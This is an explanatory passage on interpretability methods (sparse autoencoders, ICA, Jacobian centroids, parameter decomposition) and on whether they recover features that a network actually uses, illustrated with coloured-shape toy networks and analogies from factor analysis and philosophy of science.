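Critics argue that decomposing one layer's activations in isolation finds features of the activations, which describe how the data points are arranged, instead of features of the model, which are the variables its later layers use.

One of their examples has four kinds of object: red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. Suppose a network stores colour as 1 for red and −1 for blue, and shape as 1 for square and −1 for circle. The activation vectors are then (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1).

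An SAE with four components can describe these vectors in two ways. If its directions stand for red, blue, square and circle, a red square needs two components, each with a coefficient of 1. If it has one direction for each kind of object, such as (0.71, 0.71) for red squares, a single coefficient of 1.41 is enough. Both dictionaries rebuild every vector exactly, but the sparsity penalty is 2 for the first and 1.41 for the second, so the SAE learns "red square". If all four kinds are equally common, ICA instead returns colour and shape, because kurtosis is −2 along those axes but only −1 along the diagonals.

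Neither result depends on what the network does next. Suppose one network has a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$, which is active for red objects, and another that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, which is active for squares. A second network has a single neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which is 1 for red squares and 0 for everything else. The first network uses colour and shape separately, while the second uses only their combination. Since the activations feeding these neurons are identical, no method that uses only those activations can tell the two networks apart, however much data it has.

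SAEs sometimes favour separate features over combinations. If a scene contains three colours and three shapes, and every colour appears with every shape, describing it takes nine combinations but only six separate features, so the description using separate features is sparser. This still doesn't show which kind of feature the network uses.

Measuring economy in bits instead of active components gives yet another answer. Naming one of four equally common kinds of object takes 2 bits, and so does naming its colour and shape separately. But if red squares and blue circles each make up 40% of the objects and the other two kinds 10% each, an efficient code for the combinations needs only about 1.72 bits per object, while separate codes for colour and shape still need 2. The difference is the mutual information between colour and shape, which is the quantity ICA is designed to minimise.

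The size of the data set matters too, because the description has to include the dictionary. Ten colours and ten shapes make 100 combinations but only 20 separate features, so a dictionary of combinations needs 80 more directions. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, at 16 bits per number, those directions take 1.28 million bits to store. If using combinations again saves 0.28 bits per object, the total saving exceeds this after about 4.6 million objects. The shortest description can therefore change when the researcher collects more data, even though the network stays the same.

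Activations can also contain structure that the network never uses. If all of a network's inputs lie on a complicated curve, its activations will probably lie on one too, even if the network treats the input's coordinates as unrelated. A decomposition may then describe the curve in detail, even though the curve comes from the data rather than the network.

Some of the variation in a layer's activations is a by-product of computation. Suppose ten ReLU neurons together approximate $x^2$, and the next layer receives only their weighted sum. The ten activations span up to ten dimensions, but only the direction given by the output weights affects later layers. The rest is left over from building a curve out of straight pieces, and an SAE trained on the ten activations is given no information about which direction matters. Here we could find that direction by looking at the output weights, but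 finding the ones that matter would be much harder in a large layer that computes tens of thousands of functions with overlapping groups of neurons.

### Changing a component to see what happens

An obvious reply is that we can tell the two networks apart by intervening on the object, trying every combination of colour and shape. In the first network, changing the object from red to blue turns off the colour neuron whatever the object's shape. In the second, the same change turns off the neuron if the object is a square and has no effect if it is a circle. This is the interaction test from the previous section, applied to the output instead of the activations.

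But the researcher has to suspect the alternative first. Someone who has only the SAE's "red square" component could add it, see the expected change in either network, and stop there. An effect also doesn't show that the direction is exactly right. If a network reads colour along (1, 0) and shape along (0, 1), pushing the activation along (0.8, 0.6) has 80% of the effect on colour that an equal push along (1, 0) would have, and 60% of the effect on shape that one along (0, 1) would have. The critics add that such side effects are easy to miss, because nobody knows in advance what output a change without them should produce.

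Joshi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of causal question, using a model's refusal to answer harmful requests as the example. If a layer's activations predict refusal, refusal can be decoded from that layer. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, researchers can use them to control refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism, because other routes through the network may have the same effect. A claim about what would have happened on a particular prompt needs further assumptions about what stays fixed. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. They judged the claims partly by verbs such as "encodes", which researchers often use loosely, so the study does not show that half the findings are wrong.

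*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* makes finer distinctions, with six levels of claim about a feature:

- the activations contain some information about it
- a stated kind of decoder can read it accurately
- a method has recovered its direction
- replacing the activations with their reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour
- changing the feature changes behaviour through the claimed route
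- the account predicts the effects of changes it was not fitted to

Evidence for one level does not automatically support the next. Both dictionaries for the coloured shapes reconstruct the activations perfectly, so both would pass a test that replaces the activations with their reconstructions. A researcher needs evidence for the last two levels to choose between them.

Defenders of activation-based methods also reply that describing activations in terms people understand is useful, even if those terms don't match the network's own variables. For example, someone who finds components for "red square" and "red circle" has learned that the activations contain information about colour and shape, and could work out the effect of "red" by combining the effects of the two components.

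The critics answer that the same defence would justify using the network's individual neurons. Neurons describe the activations exactly, and researchers could in principle work out everything else from the later layers. They adopted SAEs because that work was too hard. If they still need the later layers to find out how the components combine, the decomposition has left out the information that was supposed to help.

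This argument is convincing for mechanisms, but less so for other purposes. To detect a topic, for example, a monitor needs only a component that tracks it reliably. Weights also do not determine what a variable is about. The same weights could separate red from blue in one data set and safe from dangerous in another, so a complete account of the computation would still need the data to give its variables meaning.

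### Directions that the output ignores

In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) define a feature as a property of the input that a network extracts and that influences the output. They call a feature spurious if the network extracts it without using it.

They propose looking for features in vectors called centroids instead of activations. A network's Jacobian $J(x)$ is a table of how much each output changes when each input number changes slightly. The centroid is the sum of its rows,

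$$\mu(x) = J(x)^{T}\mathbf{1},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. A ReLU network behaves like a single linear formula as long as the same neurons stay active, so its centroid stays the same until a neuron switches on or off. Researchers can calculate centroids for a whole network or for a single part of it. The hypothesis is that features correspond to directions among the centroids.

The coloured shapes show why this could help, because the two networks have identical activations but different centroids. In the network that uses colour and shape separately, the centroids are (1, 1) for red squares, (1, 0) for red circles, (0, 1) for blue squares and (0, 0) for blue circles, so colour and shape each add a fixed vector. In the network with the single combined neuron, the centroid is (1, 1) for red squares and (0, 0) for everything else.

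Walker and colleagues tested the idea on small pictures of clothing, which they coloured with ten colours. In some versions the colour was random, and in others it matched the type of clothing to varying degrees. They trained five networks on each version to classify the clothing, then used a linear probe to try to predict the colour from activations and from centroids. The probe worked on activations even when the colour was random and so useless for the task. It worked on centroids only to the extent that the colour helped classify the clothing.

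This is good evidence that a direction in activation space can separate inputs even when the difference doesn't affect the output. Walker and colleagues also prove that such a separation is not sufficient for a feature in their sense, because a later layer may multiply it by zero. Their argument that a separation is necessary is weaker, because it assumes that some neuron will respond to only one of the two groups of inputs.

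Centroids can also fail to reveal a direction that the network uses. If part of a network is linear, its Jacobian is the same for every input, so all its centroids are identical. For example, a network that computes $f(x) = x_1$ depends only on colour, but its centroid is always (1, 0). Adding up the Jacobian's rows can also hide a feature, because two rows cancel if one output rises with colour and the other falls by the same amount.

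The paper gives further evidence from larger models. Linear probes that separate likely from unlikely text in Llama 3.1 8B carried over better to distinguishing truth from falsehood when they used centroids. SAE directions from two versions of the vision model DINO also matched more closely when the SAEs were trained on centroids than when they were trained on activations, where many directions reached a cosine similarity of only about 0.4. But the theorem of Roeder and colleagues predicts that networks agree only up to a linear map, which can change the angles between directions, so a low cosine similarity doesn't show that a feature is spurious.

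### Looking for the units in the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) suggests that this could also settle what a feature is, by defining it in terms of the network's mechanisms. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a later version of the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts,

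$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{T},$$

where each part reads the activation along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along another, $u_c$.

A decomposition has to meet four requirements. The parts must add up to the original weights, with a remainder that should be small. As few parts as possible should be necessary for any one input. Each part should be simple. Removing any combination of the unnecessary parts, fully or partly, must not change the output.

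The last requirement is meant to prevent a method from inventing narrow parts. Suppose a network multiplies a number by 1, whatever the context. A method could split this into a part for French text and a part for English text, each with weight 1, plus a remainder of −1 to keep the total at 1. On French text, only the French part would count as necessary. But the method may keep any fraction of the English part and of the remainder, so the total could be anything from 0 to 2, and the split fails the requirement. To find such failures, training searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage.

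For the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues found about 10,000 parts in use, with an average of 205 necessary at each token. They repeated the procedure with the maximum number of parts set at between half and four times the original. By a stricter count, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, which resemble SAEs but reproduce what a layer computes, the number of components in use grew roughly in proportion to the maximum allowed. One would hope for a stable count if the network has a definite set of parts.

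The reconstruction is much less reassuring. The original model had a prediction loss of 2.71. With all the parts switched on but without the remainder, the loss was 2.72. With only the necessary parts, it rose to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The decomposition held up fairly well against a 20-step search for harmful removals but broke down completely against a 160-step one. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but by their own standard, many parts the method marks as unnecessary matter in some combinations.

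The coloured shapes also show that weights alone may not settle the question. A neuron that reads colour has the input weights (1, 0), and

$$(1, 0) = \tfrac12(1, 1) + \tfrac12(1, -1).$$

For a red square, the first half gives 1 and the second gives 0, and for a red circle the values are swapped. For blue objects, the neuron is off with or without either half. At most one half is therefore necessary for any object, and removing an unnecessary half in any way doesn't change the output. The method penalises parts that are often necessary, so it favours these two halves over a single part for "red", even though the network has a colour neuron. The split stops working if shape varies by degree, because both halves are then necessary for most red objects. The uniqueness theorem for sparse mixtures similarly depends on amounts that vary freely.

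Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, also treat decompositions of weights as non-unique in general. To address this, they decompose weights and activations together and tie each part of the weights to the features it reads or writes, which they demonstrate on Qwen 3 8B. The question of what counts as a genuine source then returns to the activations, but the weights now constrain the answer. Bushnaq and colleagues call parts that meet all four requirements strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms, provided one accepts that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

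### One general factor or many small causes

Psychologists have argued about hidden variables for more than a century. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that pupils who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and inferred that a single general factor lay behind all their scores. If test $i$ depends on this factor with strength $a_i$, and otherwise only on abilities specific to that test, the correlation between two tests is

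$$r_{ij} = a_i a_j.$$

If a single cause influences four tests with strengths of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the first two tests correlate at 0.56 and the last two at 0.30, which multiply to 0.168. Pairing the tests in either of the other two ways gives the same product, $0.48 \times 0.35$ or $0.40 \times 0.42$. Unrelated correlations are very unlikely to produce this pattern by chance, so it looks like a sign of a single cause.

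Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that it isn't. Suppose the mind contains a huge number of small, independent causes, and test $i$ draws on a random share $p_i$ of them. Two tests then have a share $p_i p_j$ of the causes in common, and their correlation is

$$r_{ij} = \frac{p_i p_j}{\sqrt{p_i p_j}} = \sqrt{p_i}\,\sqrt{p_j}.$$

The correlation between two tests is again a product of two numbers, one for each test. If the four tests draw on 64%, 49%, 36% and 25% of the causes, every correlation is the same as in Spearman's model. The general factor still summarises the scores perfectly, but it no longer corresponds to any single thing in the mind.

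Sparse activations provide more evidence than these correlations. Thomson's model in its simplest form cannot produce a strongly non-Gaussian component, because of the central limit theorem. But a version of his objection still applies. A direction for positive sentiment could be one variable that the network computes, or the total contribution of hundreds of neurons that each respond to a different cheerful word. An SAE might return the same component in both cases. Researchers can inspect and change individual neurons in a network, which Thomson and Spearman could not do in a pupil's brain.

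In a 2003 article on the theoretical status of latent, or hidden, variables, Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued that the usual way of fitting latent variable models makes sense only if one assumes that the variable exists and causes the observed scores. But the data usually concern differences between people, and a factor that explains why one pupil scores higher than another need not correspond to any process within either of them.

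SAEs and ICA both describe how activation vectors differ across many tokens, so they can't show on their own that a component does something within a single run of the network. To show that, a researcher has to intervene in that run.

The article also discusses variables that depend on their measurements instead of causing them. Socioeconomic status, for example, often summarizes a person's income, education and occupation, so a drop in status can result from losing a job but doesn't cause the loss. An SAE likewise calculates its coefficients from the activation vector, although the equation $x = As$ describes them as producing the vector. The equation may fit well in either case, so a good fit cannot show whether the coefficients produce the vector or depend on it.

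### Patterns without a single mechanism

Dennett's 1991 essay "Real Patterns" gives a standard by which a component could be real without corresponding to one thing inside the network. A pattern is real, on this standard, if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing every detail. Dennett accepted that two people could find different patterns in the same data, one simpler and the other more accurate, and that there might be no further fact about which was right. SAEs of different sizes involve the same trade-off between simplicity and accuracy.

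*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a defence of using language models to study human language, applies this idea to grammar. It argues that a grammatical rule can be real and explain behaviour even if no single circuit in a brain or a network corresponds to it. Its main analogy is with beliefs. Most people believe that the moon is not made of cheese, though few have ever had the thought, so probably nothing in their heads was storing it. The belief still helps predict what they would say if asked.

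By this standard, Spearman's factor is real even if Thomson was right about its causes, and "red square" is real even in a network that treats colour and shape separately. This is a reasonable use of the word, but knowing that a component is real in this sense isn't enough to predict what will happen if someone changes it. The same paper warns that an overly flexible analysis method can find structure that a network does not have.

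Philosophers of science add that a system can have several correct decompositions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) objects to the search for the "One True Decomposition". Biologists explain a nerve cell's firing by its ion channels and an animal's behaviour by its nerve cells, without asking which is the real mechanism. In the same way, one decomposition of a network might be best for controlling its output and another for explaining how it generalises. If so, it's not necessarily a problem that SAEs of different sizes find broader or narrower components.

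They also point out that "feature" can mean either something inside the network, such as a direction, or what that thing represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content. The distinction is also useful for sources, because asking whether "the source" existed beforehand conflates the two. The topic of a text exists before the network reads it, but the direction that represents the topic exists only because of training.

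Several decompositions can be correct at different levels, but that doesn't make every decomposition correct. Biologists' accounts of cells and ion channels are compatible because the channels explain how the cells fire. "Red square" and "red plus square", however, are competing accounts of what the next layer does, and each is right about one of the two small networks above and wrong about the other.

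Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a network that generalises must have picked up structure from its training data, so its internal computation already contains a definite explanation of its behaviour for researchers to find. They compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists also had to posit to explain what they observed. They call a researcher's explanation faithful to the extent that it reproduces the network's activations at every layer, as well as its output.

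This standard rules out explanations that only give the right answers, but it does not single out one set of features. The coloured shapes can be described as combinations or as separate properties, and both descriptions can reproduce every activation exactly. Physicists accepted particles because theories that included them predicted the results of new experiments. Reproducing existing activations does not test whether a description can make such predictions.

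Joshi and colleagues take a position between these views. They treat identifiability as a claim about what the evidence determines, rather than about which entities exist. In their example, two iron filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals that one is magnetised. Similarly, researchers can tell the two networks with identical activations apart if they can run the later layers. In both cases, the difference exists whether or not researchers have the tools to detect it.

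### One component and four answers

The coloured pictures of clothing show how much the meanings can differ. In the version with random colours, a network's activations separate one colour, such as red, from the others along one direction.

Red is about as genuine as a source can be, if a source is a factor behind the data. Walker and colleagues chose the colour at random, independently of the type of clothing and before the network received the picture, so the colour is as separate from the rest of the picture as one speaker is from another.

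Colour does not appear to be a genuine source in the sense of a variable in the network's computation. The correct classification does not depend on colour, and the centroids contain little trace of it. Because centroids can miss information, a direct test would be to recolour a picture and check whether the classification changes.

A short, accurate description of the activations would probably include red, because colour affects a large part of each picture. A description of a later layer might not need to include red if the network has discarded most of the information about colour by then.

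Colour information also recurs. The probes could read it in networks with different random starting weights. But this doesn't show that the networks use it, because they all received coloured pictures and even an untrained network might preserve the colours.

Now suppose that the colour matches the type of clothing. Colour is then useful to the network, so red may become a genuine variable in the computation. But it is no longer independent of the clothing, which makes it a worse source by the standard of ICA. If every shirt is red and nothing else is, a researcher can't tell from the pictures whether a component stands for "red" or for "shirt", and would have to show the network a blue shirt to find out.
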